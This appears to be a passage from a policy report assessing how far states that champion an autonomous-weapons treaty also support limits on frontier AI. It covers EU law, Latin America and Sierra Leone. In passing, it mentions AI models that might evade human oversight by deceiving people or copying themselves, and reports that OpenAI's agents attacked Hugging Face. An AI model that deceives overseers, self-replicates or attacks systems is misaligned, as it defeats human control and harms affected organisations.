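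The government presented the proposed UN AI centre in Vienna and the weapons treaty in the same announcement. Meinl-Reisinger supported the centre and called for binding rules to stop autonomous weapons from taking control over life and death, according to 5min.at's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*. The Chancellery also named the IAEA as a model for the centre, five weeks after she had cited the agency in arguing for the treaty. Austria plans to make regulating AI weapons a priority during its 2027–2028 term on the UN Security Council.

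This is the clearest connection between the two subjects in Austria's record. Some of the same people may work on both. The foreign ministry will negotiate the centre's mandate and funding in 2027, Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* reported. In April 2024, the ministry's coordinator for technology diplomacy moderated a panel on autonomous weapons that Kmentt introduced, according to an announcement by TU Wien CAIML, an AI centre at Vienna's technical university.

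But Austria would have reasons to want the centre even if it had no interest in disarmament. International organisations bring jobs, conferences and prestige, and Vienna already hosts the IAEA and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty. Any Austrian politician bidding for a technical agency would mention the IAEA. Geneva wants to host the centre too, and Vindobona considered it the strongest rival, partly because more than 3,000 people had gone there for the Global Dialogue that summer.

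Austria also wants more access to advanced AI. In June 2026, after the United States had restricted foreign users' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Pröll wrote to the European Commission asking it to explore how the company could establish itself in the EU. He argued that Europe should not be cut off from the most important innovations, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno's *След забраната от САЩ*. He had earlier led work on a declaration on digital sovereignty (less dependence on foreign technology), which all 27 EU members supported in November 2025, according to APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2025). When he and Stocker met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in October, they also met an Austrian developer at OpenAI and discussed how to attract talent.

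Concern about access to AI extends beyond the G77. Austria is rich enough to buy frontier models but still depends on foreign governments to let companies sell them. When reporters in New York asked Stocker about AI, he called it both an opportunity and a risk and said that people should keep decisions over life and death, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *UNO*. He wanted to limit weapons because of what they do, and to manage AI while keeping its benefits. The weapons campaign may have helped shape how Austria describes its AI centre, but the bid for an international headquarters explains at least as much.

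The centre would not yet put Austria firmly at step 3. An international body of that kind would provide standards and expertise, but the government has not said that the centre could also inspect models without a company's permission or act when a model crosses a capability threshold. Vindobona's comparison with an IAEA-style testing authority goes further than the official plan. Austria intends to draw up the centre's tasks, structure and funding in 2027, according to *Österreich schlägt Wien als Sitz für UN-KI-Zentrum vor* (Schwarz-Goerlich, 2026). Those details will show whether Austria wants the centre to regulate AI or to be a place for experts to meet.

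### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", roughly the possibility of serious harm across the EU.

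The Act presumes systemic risk when developers have used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train a model. Providers can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission and then has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
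- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and intrusion

The Commission alone enforces these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

The EU AI Act applies the same rules for frontier models in Austria, Ireland and Belgium as in Finland, which has left the landmine treaty. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a member state could support strict duties on AI companies at home while opposing any limit on autonomous weapons. All 27 governments endorsed the final compromise on the Act in February 2024, so their endorsement does not distinguish the treaty's champions from other member states.

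EU members also give up little by signing an international call for mandatory testing. European firms might even benefit if foreign competitors faced the same duties everywhere.

A member state's support for measures beyond the Act is more informative. The leaders called for independent evaluators with sufficient access to a model, whereas the Act lets the provider do much of the evaluation itself. The EU's code of practice includes outside evaluation, but signing it is voluntary. The Act also does not create a body outside the EU. Austria and Ireland went a little beyond their existing obligations when they joined the call, and Austria went further by proposing the centre. However, EU signatories that have never championed the treaty, such as Denmark and Estonia, also went beyond their obligations by joining the call.

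A government's position on delaying the AI Act would be weak evidence of its views on frontier AI. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. The core duties for general-purpose models already applied. Austria could have supported the postponement to help small businesses and still wanted strict tests for frontier models, or opposed it for reasons unrelated to those models.

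### Ireland and Belgium

Ireland has been trying to limit dangerous technologies for longer than Austria. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began a campaign at the UN to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and ten years later Ireland was the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has since helped to lead the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Given this record, Ireland seems as likely as any government to connect autonomous weapons with frontier AI.

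Ireland signed the September call at its launch, but its prime minister, Micheál Martin, explained the concern about AI differently. He said that day that "quite a number of states are now quite concerned", and attributed this to what they had been reading over the previous few weeks, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. That suggests the concern came from the summer's incidents and warnings. He was describing other governments as much as his own, so Ireland may still have had an older motive, though his remark is not evidence of one.

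Signing may have been slightly more awkward for Ireland than for Austria, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin and the state relies heavily on their corporation tax. But the companies already had to comply with the AI Act, and several of their leaders were asking for a slowdown themselves. Ireland also held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2026, which gave it a reason to join a call that the Commission's president had signed. It had endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, the same week that it supported the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, so the timing does not show that one commitment led to the other.

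Belgium is the hardest of the three to explain by carry-over from weapons to frontier AI. It is one of the treaty's leading champions, and Tiroler Tageszeitung reported that António Guterres named it with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria as a partner in pressing for new rules. Yet it was absent from the leaders' call at the launch, though it may have joined since. If its work on weapons had created a strong wish to limit frontier AI, Belgium could easily have joined early, because its diplomats deal with the Commission and with Dutch and German officials every day.

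Belgium chaired the Council when the member states approved the AI Act in 2024. The presidency rotates on a fixed schedule, so holding it is little evidence of leadership on frontier AI. Spain, which is not among the treaty's champions, had chaired the decisive negotiations a few months earlier.

### Switzerland and New Zealand

Switzerland and New Zealand should be more informative than the EU members because neither has to apply the AI Act. Both are rich democracies that sponsor the weapons resolutions and wanted treaty negotiations at the time of the Vienna conference. Neither signed the September call at its launch.

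In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a general AI law modelled on the EU's. It chose instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change existing Swiss laws sector by sector where necessary. It asked officials to draft legislation by the end of 2026. Parties to the convention must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, which resembles step 4, but each party decides for itself. The convention sets no capability threshold for frontier models and does not cover national defence.

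Switzerland also develops AI with public money. In September 2025 its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model whose training data and methods anyone can examine. Apertus is well behind the frontier, so limits on the most powerful systems would hardly affect it. But a licensing requirement for all large models or a rule that discouraged open release might affect it.

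The Swiss government signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts on frontier AI, which puts it at a voluntary form of step 2. It may be absent from the September list because it was about to preside over the weapons conference and prefers to act as a host and mediator. It may also have been reluctant to endorse a proposed new institution before knowing whether Geneva or Vienna would host it. Neither explanation suggests that the weapons treaty had much influence on Swiss AI policy.

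New Zealand shows less sign of extending its support for an autonomous weapons treaty to limits on frontier AI. In July 2025 its government published its first national AI strategy, which described its approach to regulation as light-touch. The government planned to rely mainly on existing laws and encourage businesses to adopt AI, and it did not aim to build frontier models at home. This is close to the position expected of states that put development first, although New Zealand is a high-income country. It signed the ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024, but the statement required no new domestic law.

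New Zealand has led on technology before, but it took an attack at home to prompt it. After a gunman broadcast his murder of worshippers at two Christchurch mosques in 2019, its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president persuaded governments and internet companies to commit to removing violent extremist material. New Zealand had already had a nuclear-free policy since the 1980s and had long supported disarmament, so a reputation for restraint in one field does not seem to lead automatically to leadership in another. The country may need a reason of its own to act on frontier AI, and its 2025 AI strategy treats slow adoption as the more immediate problem.

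### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is on none of the lists of champions. It is a UN observer, so it cannot vote in the General Assembly and has only limited rights to sponsor resolutions. But it is a party to the CCW and has argued there for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its representative spoke at the opening of the Vienna conference, just before Tallinn did.

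Pope Francis had connected weapons and AI in general a few months earlier. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he warned about autonomous weapons and asked governments to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". By including development, he asked for more than Austria has. He did not say what the treaty should forbid, or whether companies would need permission to train powerful models, so his appeal could fit anywhere from step 2 to step 4. In June 2024 he told the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

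Leo XIV, who succeeded him in May 2025, gave AI even greater prominence. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI was part of another. In his message for 1 January 2026, he objected to leaders handing decisions about life and death to machines. In May 2026 he issued an encyclical on AI, one of the most authoritative letters a pope can write. stol.it mentioned it alongside the UN's warnings about the dangers of AI.

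The popes explain their concern in terms of human dignity, which in Catholic teaching does not depend on whether a machine is military. Related objections can therefore apply to a weapon that reduces a person to a target and to an employer's software that reduces a person to a score. This is the most direct connection between the two issues among these supporters. Both objections come from a doctrine much older than either campaign, so the Holy See could have objected to other uses of AI without first championing the weapons treaty.

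Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July 2026 and issued a declaration at Rome's city hall, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). They wanted a treaty to forbid "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. The Holy See evidently welcomed the discussion, but the laureates were speaking for themselves, not setting Vatican policy, and the treaty they proposed would limit a military use of AI.

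### How far each supporter goes

The grades below are based on what each government has publicly supported. A grade does not imply that the government intends to pass a law. For EU members, the grades distinguish existing law from positions taken internationally.

| Supporter | Place on the scale of limits | Best evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Step 2, with an outline of step 3 | Presented its AI centre together with the weapons treaty, but also wants the headquarters and access to advanced AI |
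| Ireland | Step 2, and willing to explore step 3 | Its prime minister referred to recent news |
| Belgium | Step 2 through EU law | No clear link to its work on weapons |
| Switzerland | Voluntary form of step 2 | Prefers changes to existing laws and a role as host |
| New Zealand | Step 1, with some support for step 2 | Puts adoption first at home |
| Holy See | A binding treaty, between steps 2 and 4 | Applies human dignity to both subjects |

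Austria's other statements give a reason to connect its support for the leaders' call with its disarmament policy, which the list of signatories alone does not. Officials have discussed the two subjects together, they already wanted binding AI rules before the summer's incidents, and they were asking for access to frontier models at the same time. These facts make some explanations more likely, but they do not settle which one mattered most when the Chancellery decided to sign.

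Public statements are also a biased guide to motive, since governments give the reasons that sound best. Stocker was unlikely to tell Hinton that Austria wanted the conference business, even if it did. Decisions about staff and money are harder to misrepresent. If Austria assigns the centre's negotiations to Kmentt's colleagues and seeks powers to verify what companies report, the weapons campaign will have had a real influence on its AI policy. If it assigns them to officials who handle bids for international organisations, and settles for a training institute, the older explanation that Austria wants to host headquarters will be much more plausible.

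## Costa Rica, Mexico and Brazil

Costa Rica, Mexico and Brazil all sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but none had joined the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI at its launch. In one respect they are a better test than Austria or Ireland of whether states that champion a weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act does not bind them, so any limits on frontier models they support are their own choice.

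All three have positions on civilian AI, but they want different things. Costa Rica mostly wants shared methods for testing AI systems and a part in designing them. Mexico has led on AI in nuclear weapons, which is a military issue. Brazil wants governments to regulate large technology companies, which may or may not limit frontier AI.

### The Belén Communiqué

In February 2023 Costa Rica's government and a local foundation, FUNPADEM, held the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. Nearly every Latin American and Caribbean country sent officials to San José, and thirteen countries from elsewhere sent observers. The region's governments adopted the Belén Communiqué, in which they agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". According to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*,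 by two Human Rights Watch campaigners, this was the first regional meeting on the subject to call for a treaty, though larger groups, including the Non-Aligned Movement of 125 states, had already done so.

The Belén Communiqué was also stronger than two texts released a week earlier, neither of which contained a proposal for new law. The United States had proposed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed. The US State Department (2023) responded to the communiqué by repeating that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty.

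Sources disagree about how many states supported the communiqué. Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership* counted 33, which is every independent country in the region, while the ICRC counted 32. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reported that 29 took part in the conference. Support could exceed attendance because diplomats had discussed the text in New York and Geneva beforehand, and a government could endorse it without sending anyone to San José.

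Eight months later, six of the observers (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland) joined Costa Rica, Mexico and Brazil in sponsoring the first General Assembly resolution. The conference probably helped bring this coalition together, although most of its members wanted a treaty anyway.

The region's 33 states were united on weapons, but none of them signed the September call at its launch. That would happen by chance only about one time in fifty, but the organisers' mostly northern European contacts are a simpler explanation than a change of mind about human control.

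### What the region told the Secretary-General

In May 2024, 22 countries sent the UN Secretary-General a joint submission on autonomous weapons. Nineteen were Latin American, and the others were Spain, Portugal and Andorra. The submission, printed in the Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly, reproduces a communiqué that Ibero-American leaders had adopted in Santo Domingo a month after the San José conference. It repeats the request for urgent negotiations and stresses "meaningful human control". It refers to "emerging technologies" but not to artificial intelligence, so a government could support it without taking a position on AI in general.

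Some of the same countries went further in another submission. Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and ten other states, with the State of Palestine, promoted a draft protocol that would forbid anyone to design or develop autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. It would also require rigorous testing of the weapons it allows. Mexico and Brazil were not in this group. Mexico sent its own views in addition to joining the Ibero-American text, but Brazil appears in the report only as a party to that text.

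Argentina's submission shows that the region's commitment on weapons implied little about its position on AI. Argentina, though not one of the treaty's champions, had joined the Ibero-American text and helped propose the draft protocol. Yet it insisted that new measures should "neither limit nor deny the right of States" to develop or acquire autonomous technologies, including AI. It also worried that regulation might leave the benefits to richer countries. Its diplomats evidently saw no contradiction between a treaty on weapons and freedom to develop the technology behind them.

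Costa Rica made a milder distinction. It wanted countries to use new technologies for peaceful purposes such as health care, education and climate action, and it rejected technologies that promote armed conflict. Under that principle, a government can oppose a weapon because of its purpose, but it has no reason to restrict a frontier model built to write software, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

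### Costa Rica and the Scientific Panel

Costa Rica and Spain jointly led the negotiations that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, gave the job to the two countries' ambassadors, Maritza Chan and Héctor Gómez. They chaired the first meeting on 17 January 2025, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025).

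The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that Chan and Gómez consulted outside organisations in February, circulated a first draft of the resolution in March and scheduled a fifth reading for 12 May. On 17 July they sent out a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which means that a text stands unless a government objects before the deadline (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). The deadline was one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August, and Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), called the two ambassadors' leadership key to the consensus.

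Chan had also presented the Belén Communiqué in 2023, so she had organised a region around autonomous weapons before leading the UN's main negotiation on civilian AI. One would expect to see this if personal networks carry support from one campaign to another. But a small country's ambassador in New York deals with almost everything, and Yang chose Chan for the job. Her experience may have made her a good candidate without affecting what Costa Rica wanted from the negotiation.

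The resolution is poor evidence of Costa Rica's wishes, since a facilitator has to find wording that everyone will accept. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists "robust human oversight" among the Dialogue's subjects, along with help for developing countries to obtain powerful computers and the development of open AI models. Governments can therefore use the Dialogue to argue for restrictions or to seek more computing power.

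### What Costa Rica asks for itself

Paula Bogantes Zamora, who has served as Costa Rica's science and technology minister, spoke for the country on 7 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she co-chaired a session on safe and trustworthy AI. She said that the world had enough principles but "needs a common way to prove they're being implemented." According to the United Nations transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, she mainly proposed "minimal viable interoperability", meaning that countries would keep their own laws but describe and test AI systems in ways that others could understand.

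She wanted governments to make progress by the 2027 Dialogue on common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports usable across borders. They would also develop ways to evaluate models in many languages, because models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. Later, countries could recognise each other's tests, audits and certificates. Costa Rica could then rely on a competent foreign test instead of building its own laboratory.

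These proposals mostly belong to step 2 on the scale of limits (transparency, testing and incident reporting). Bogantes did not say that companies would have to submit their models for testing, and she wanted countries to introduce the measures at a pace that suited their institutions. She also spoke at length about inequality. She said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks get measured.

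Bogantes's comments on AI agents come closest to Costa Rica's position on weapons. She wanted people to be able to identify an agent, trace who had delegated a task to it, audit what it did and withdraw its permissions. Two years earlier, Costa Rica had asked that people be able to deactivate autonomous weapons and trace their actions to a human decision-maker. The principle is much the same, but the two positions may have developed independently, since anyone who lets software act on their behalf has reason to want a record of what it does and a way to turn it off. Bogantes gave an Estonian project as her example and did not mention weapons in her opening remarks.

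After the September call, Bogantes wrote an article in La Nación, *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*, with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and had co-chaired the Geneva session with her. They cited industry leaders' warnings about loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and proposed closer links between scientists and policymakers and a common baseline for safety. By then Costa Rica's concern about frontier AI, or at least Bogantes's, had evidently become more urgent. A baseline could become a limit if governments made it compulsory. However, the article was a personal contribution to a newspaper, so it is weaker evidence of policy than her remarks in Geneva.

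Costa Rica's domestic work on AI has more to do with institutions and access. It published a national AI strategy in 2024, and El Financiero's *Costa Rica destaca por su estrategia para la IA* reported that a regional consultancy considered it Central America's first. Three AI bills were before the legislature, and business representatives warned that rules copied from Europe would burden small companies. The data protection agency lacks the money, specialist staff and tools to audit an algorithm, so Costa Rica seems to have a practical reason for its interest in other countries' tests.

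Two other assessments suggest the same. Murillo's *Evaluación de IA* (2026) reports that a September 2026 study by the UN Development Programme and the science ministry identified governance and narrower digital divides as priorities. Ibarra's *Ranking de Centroamérica en el Índice Latinoamericano de IA de CEPAL 2026* describes a regional index that gave Costa Rica 80.5 points for governance but only 45 for research, development and adoption. *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs*, from UN DCO, the UN office that coordinates development work, praised the country's leadership on safe AI but argued mainly for cheap tools that run on ordinary devices.

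Costa Rica may have had a diplomatic reason to be careful that September. It had nominated Rebeca Grynspan for UN Secretary-General, and its ambassador devoted much of his General Assembly speech to her candidacy, according to Infobae's *Costa Rica pide que Rebeca Grynspan lidere la ONU* (2026). Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate. In the same debate, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A government seeking American consent might reasonably avoid signing a call for an international body a few weeks before the decision. There is no direct evidence that Costa Rica reasoned this way, and it may not have been invited.

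### Mexico's record on weapons and frontier AI

Mexico has been trying to limit other countries' nuclear weapons for decades. It led the negotiations on the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a zone free of nuclear weapons, and its chief negotiator, Alfonso García Robles, later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. This history is enough to explain why Mexico proposed a resolution in 2025 demanding human control over nuclear command systems.

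In its 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, Mexico argued that treaties provide "a sense of commitment and certainty that other types of instruments do not", are the only way for all states to participate as equals, and protect against a patchwork of national rules. Each of these points would also support a treaty on frontier AI. Mexicans use models that companies develop mainly under American and Chinese law, and their government has little say in either. But the submission applies this reasoning only to weapons and treats AI as one component of them.

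Mexico signed the ministerial statement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, in which ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if a model were able to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Mexico had therefore accepted the concern about loss of control two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The statement was not binding, and Claudia Sheinbaum succeeded Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president that October. Her government joined about sixty others in a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but that text was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable.

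Mexico had no general AI law at the end of 2025. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills, many of them about particular harms such as faked images. Some legislators wanted to amend the constitution first to give Congress explicit power to regulate AI. Meanwhile, the government was trying to obtain more AI capacity. In November 2025 President Sheinbaum announced a public supercomputer called Coatlicue, which officials expected to be the most powerful in Latin America. Mexico's disarmament diplomacy appears to have had little influence on either the bills or the supercomputer.

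Dependence on American trade might explain some of Mexico's caution, but it cannot be the whole reason Mexico did not sign the September call. Most of Mexico's exports go to the United States, and its trade agreement with the United States and Canada restricts governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software. The agreement does allow regulators to ask for code in a specific investigation, so it would not rule out testing. Canada is also a party and sells most of its exports to the United States, but it signed the call.

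Mexico supports human control of both autonomous weapons and nuclear forces, so its position carries over from one military subject to another. Its support for limits on frontier AI is weaker. It signed the Seoul statement, but so did Japan, India and the United States, so its signature need not be a result of its weapons campaign.

### Lula's case against the technology companies

On 22 September 2026, the day after the leaders' call, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly that a few technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". He accused them of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, and said that failing to regulate the big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". The quotations are from Xinhua, which had some reason to favour criticism of mostly American companies, but Lula has made similar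 arguments for years.

Lula is mainly concerned about who has power. A few foreign companies control services that Brazilian voters, newspapers and public offices depend on. Brazilians cannot vote those companies out, and their government may be unable to make them obey the law. Countries without their own data centres or models become customers who must accept whatever terms they are offered. Lula therefore wants parliaments to regulate companies within their borders and the UN, where Brazil has the same vote as the United States, to handle issues that cross borders.

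Brazilian officials have had practical reasons to worry about foreign technology companies, apart from any threat of a hostile superintelligence. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge suspended the social network X after it refused to follow court orders and had no legal representative in the country. X complied and returned in October. In July 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 50 per cent on Brazilian goods, and Brazil's treatment of American social media companies was among his complaints.

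People who warn of catastrophe worry instead that a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous whoever owns it, because its developers may lose control of it or somebody may use it to make a weapon. A frontier model built by the Brazilian state would address many of Lula's objections about sovereignty, but someone worried about loss of control would see it as one more model to test and perhaps stop.

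Brazil wants more AI of its own. A 2024 national plan proposed investing about 23 billion reais over four years, including in a supercomputer. Brazil already has 87.7 per cent of the specialised AI chips that the regional index counted, and only Brazil and Colombia have assigned an explicit budget to their plans, according to Ibarra. Brazil is a major power in Latin America but a minor one in frontier AI, so it has reason to resent the concentration of AI and some hope of reducing it.

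French President Emmanuel Macron made a related argument in the same debate. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and governments to be able to audit models instead of relying on a few private actors. He also said France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier AI. A demand for sovereignty can therefore come with support for testing and plans to build more powerful systems.

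A Latin American government can worry about both sovereignty and catastrophe, as Colombia does. Its UN ambassador, Mauricio Gaona, said that "the concern is loss of control" and asked for limits and rules before AI systems become too autonomous to supervise, as reported in Valora Analitik's *Embajador de Colombia ante la ONU lanza advertencia*. He also warned that countries which only buy AI would fall behind those that make it. Colombia supports the weapons treaty and joined the sponsors of the 2025 resolution late. It has similar worries to Brazil about dependence but puts much more emphasis on catastrophe, which suggests that Brazil's emphasis on sovereignty comes from its own politics and recent disputes.

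### BRICS and the Senate's AI bill

Brazil chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, when the group's leaders issued a statement on AI governance at their July summit in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN at the centre of international rules, respect for each country's own laws, and better access to technology and skills for developing countries. They acknowledged that AI carries risks but did not propose mandatory tests for frontier models or a threshold at which development should stop. The statement belongs at step 1, and most of its specific requests concern access.

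The other BRICS members limited what Brazil could achieve. They include Russia, which blocked much of the weapons treaty in Geneva, and India, which considers such a treaty premature. Brazil therefore works on civilian AI with governments that oppose its position on autonomous weapons. BRICS membership did not prevent South Africa and the United Arab Emirates from supporting frontier limits, and both signed the September call at its launch.

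Brazil's AI bill is far more specific. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU's AI Act, it bases legal duties on the risk a system poses. Developers of general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk would have to assess and reduce foreseeable dangers, and companies would have to report serious incidents. Fines could reach 50 million reais for each violation or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil.

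The Senate's version would also ban certain uses of AI (step 4). For example, it would prohibit governments from scoring citizens and anyone from developing or using AI in autonomous weapons. The weapons ban is the most direct connection between the two subjects in the three countries' records. The EU's AI Act contains no such ban, so Brazil's senators did not simply copy that law. But the bill exempts systems made and used only for national defence, so the ban might apply to a police force or private company but not to the army.

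A shared list of prohibitions does not show that one idea led to the other. The senators may have listed autonomous weapons among the worst uses of AI because Brazil's diplomats had campaigned against them, or because most people find them alarming. The duties on powerful general-purpose systems are in a different part of the bill and resemble the European ones. The influence of the weapons campaign could therefore explain the ban on weapons fairly well, but hardly explain the rules for frontier models.

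### Whether regulating companies limits frontier AI

One could count Lula's speech as support for limits on frontier AI. The companies he criticised include some of the few that build frontier models, and strict rules for them would probably affect those models. His complaint about a race also resembles what supporters of a pause say.

Much of what governments do to regulate technology companies would not limit frontier AI. Brazil could tax digital advertising, make social networks remove illegal posts or stop a company from buying its rivals without preventing laboratories from training larger models. Breaking up a dominant company might increase the number of laboratories competing to build frontier models. A rule that applied only to giant companies would not cover a small one that produced a dangerous model.

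A demand for regulation should therefore count only if it would make developers test, disclose or refrain from something because of what their models can do. Lula's quoted remarks do not meet that condition, but the Senate bill's duties for systemic risk do, as does the voluntary Bletchley declaration that Brazil endorsed in 2023. Brazil's place on the scale is based on those two texts, not on the president's harsher language. The Senate is not the government, however, and the deputies could still weaken its bill.

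| Country | Strongest position on civilian AI | Place on the scale of limits | Link with autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Comparable tests and incident reports, with later recognition of each other's certificates | Voluntary form of step 2 | Similar ideas about tracing and stopping machines, but no stated link |
| Mexico | The Seoul statement on severe risks | Step 1, with some support for step 2 | Connects AI with autonomous and nuclear weapons, not with limits on commercial models |
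| Brazil | The Senate's AI bill | Step 2, with some bans from step 4, if the bill becomes law | The bill covers both, while Lula argues from sovereignty and equality |

The three countries will have another chance to support limits on frontier AI in 2027. The resolution that Chan and Gómez negotiated requires the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to consult governments on the priorities for international AI governance. Brazil could ask there for the duties in its Senate bill, and Mexico could repeat its case for treaties, though most developing countries in that forum would rather talk about computing power.

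## Sierra Leone and the developing-country groups

Sierra Leone is the poorest of the 22 champion states by income per person. Strict tests for American and Chinese developers would place very little direct burden on it, yet its ministers seem to have said almost nothing about such tests. When they discuss civilian AI, they talk about jobs, skills and public services. The developing-country groups that Sierra Leone belongs to have much the same priorities.

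### The Freetown conference

In April 2024 Sierra Leone invited the members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) to Freetown for two days of talks on autonomous weapons. It was the first African meeting on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*.

The states wanted a treaty largely for regional reasons. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), they wrote that poorly regulated arms traffic had already made West Africa's conflicts worse. They expected autonomous weapons to be easy to copy, and worried that terrorists and criminal networks would acquire them. During Sierra Leone's civil war, from 1991 to 2002, the rebels got many of their guns from across the Liberian border.

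The governments made four commitments in Freetown, all about weapons. The most important was to support urgent negotiation of a binding treaty "with specific prohibitions and regulations". They also agreed to work towards a common regional position. In the preamble, they wrote that AI could help economies grow if it were "equitably developed and shared" but could otherwise deepen inequality. They did not ask for money, computing power or training in return for supporting the treaty.

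In his opening speech, Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, separated weapons from other technology. "Our concern is not advanced technology and innovation," he told the delegates (Bio, 2024, *Keynote Address*), and he described the directorate his government had set up to promote both. He wanted governance to keep pace with technological change, but his main example was AI in weapons. A government with this view can lead on a weapons treaty without wanting any limit on frontier models.

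Bio also said that West African countries should help shape global norms and not be "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". That ambition could apply to any technology. If Sierra Leone's work on weapons has influenced its diplomacy on civilian AI, it may have led the country to demand a say in the rules more than to seek restraint.

### Sierra Leone's policy on civilian AI

Sierra Leone was a member of the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025, and Bio told the Freetown conference that the country would use its seat to argue for a rules-based order. The Council's high-level debates on AI in December 2024 and September 2025 were both about peace and security, since the Council has no role in training engineers or paying for data centres. The seat therefore gave Sierra Leone much more reason to talk about AI in war than about commercial models.

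At home, the government has focused on making more use of technology. It adopted a ten-year innovation and digital strategy in 2019, and in May 2026 the technology ministry announced plans for the country's first national AI strategy, according to TechAfrica News' *Sierra Leone Advances Artificial Intelligence Agenda to Expand Digital Opportunities* (2026). The AI strategy will draw on a study with the World Bank that assesses how ready the country is to adopt AI in terms of computing infrastructure, skills, and policy and regulation.

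In The Calabash Newspaper's *Government and World Bank Join Forces to Advance AI Strategy*, the technology minister, Salima Bah, said the government was asking "which national challenges AI can help us solve today". The article lists education, health care and public administration as priorities. The strategy may well include some rules, because regulation is part of the study. These would probably cover the use of AI in Sierra Leone, where only about a third of people have electricity, rather than the training of models in places like California.

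In June 2026 the labour minister, Mohamed Rahman Swaray, told the International Labour Conference in Geneva that AI was a matter of development, employment and social justice (The Calabash Newspaper, 2026). He also warned that a wider digital divide would harm Africa (Mission of Sierra Leone, 2026). His speech is weak evidence of Sierra Leone's position on frontier AI, because it was about AI and decent work, and a labour minister was unlikely to bring up models that escape their developers' control.

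When Sierra Leone hosted the West Africa Internet Governance Forum in 2026, Bah also said that AI, cybersecurity, data governance and digital inclusion required a coordinated regional response, according to *Sierra Leone officially opened the 18th Edition* (2026), published by the country's Ministry of Communication, Technology and Innovation. Bio was chairing ECOWAS at the time. The bloc had already agreed in Freetown on a position on autonomous weapons, so Sierra Leone knew how to organise one on frontier AI, but there is no sign that it has tried.

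Sierra Leone therefore belongs at step 1 on the scale of limits (shared science and dialogue). It has supported human control in military matters more than once, including in the 2025 vote on nuclear command systems, but has not asked for anything similar for commercial AI.

### What the developing-country groups ask for

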